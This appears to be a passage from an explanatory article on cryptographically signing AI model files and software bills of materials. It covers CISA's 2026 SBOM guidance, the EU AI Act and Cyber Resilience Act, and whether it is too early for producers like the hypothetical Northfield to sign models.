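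In July 2026 CISA and agencies from 13 other countries updated their guidance for software in general. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds the author's signature and component hashes to the recommended minimum, but no elements specific to AI. According to the guidance, a signature can show that a list reached the recipient unchanged, but accuracy and completeness need other kinds of assurance. SBOM authors should also distinguish information they don't know from information they are withholding. This would be useful in a training record, because an unknown dataset origin calls for a different response than a withheld one.

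Both documents are voluntary. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts the AI guidance with parallel obligations under the EU's AI Act, which are binding once they take effect. The firm adds that a bill of materials could help companies meet at least some of those obligations.

Article 53 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to document how they trained and tested them, and to publish a summary of the training content. It doesn't require a cryptographic signature or proof for either document, so Northfield could comply with an accurate but unsigned description of Heron's training. According to CISA, a separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a bill of materials in their technical documentation.

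Regulators can investigate a company and penalise false statements, so they may not need cryptographic proof as much as a distant customer does. A signature would still help them, because the company couldn't later replace an inconvenient training record and deny having published the original.

### Is it too early to sign models?

Meiklejohn and colleagues consider three possible objections to their proposal: that supply-chain attacks aren't the most urgent problem with open models, that the tools and the field change too quickly for a lasting solution, and that any effective solution would cost too much.

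Signing a model's files takes little time, since even a very large model takes only about half an hour to hash. The rest of the chain is harder to support. Proofs of training still require far too much computation for large models, and somebody has to pay for independent rebuilds and for staff to maintain policies.

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that registries should adopt signing first. If signing happened in the registry instead of in the many programs used to train models, those programs could keep changing without breaking the signing process. Evidence from Maven Central and Docker Hub supports starting with registries, although the hospital then has to trust any registry that signs for its users, as Kaggle does.

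Model-signing tools are still unsettled. IBM calls model signing experimental and warns that future changes may break existing uses. When IBM switched from signing with an account to signing with certificates, anyone whose policy named the old account had to rewrite it for Granite 5.0. A hospital with a small technical staff could reasonably wait before building a strict policy around one format.

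Urgency is harder to judge. Signing alone does little against impersonation such as the fake Privacy Filter repository. Software that refused unsigned or unexpected models by default would do more, but its developers can't turn that on while most models are unsigned.

Producers can sign now without waiting for that to change. Signing takes little effort, and a late signature can't fully make up for the delay. If Northfield waits until 2030 to sign Heron 1.0, the log entry will show only that the files existed in 2030, not that they are the ones Northfield released in 2026.
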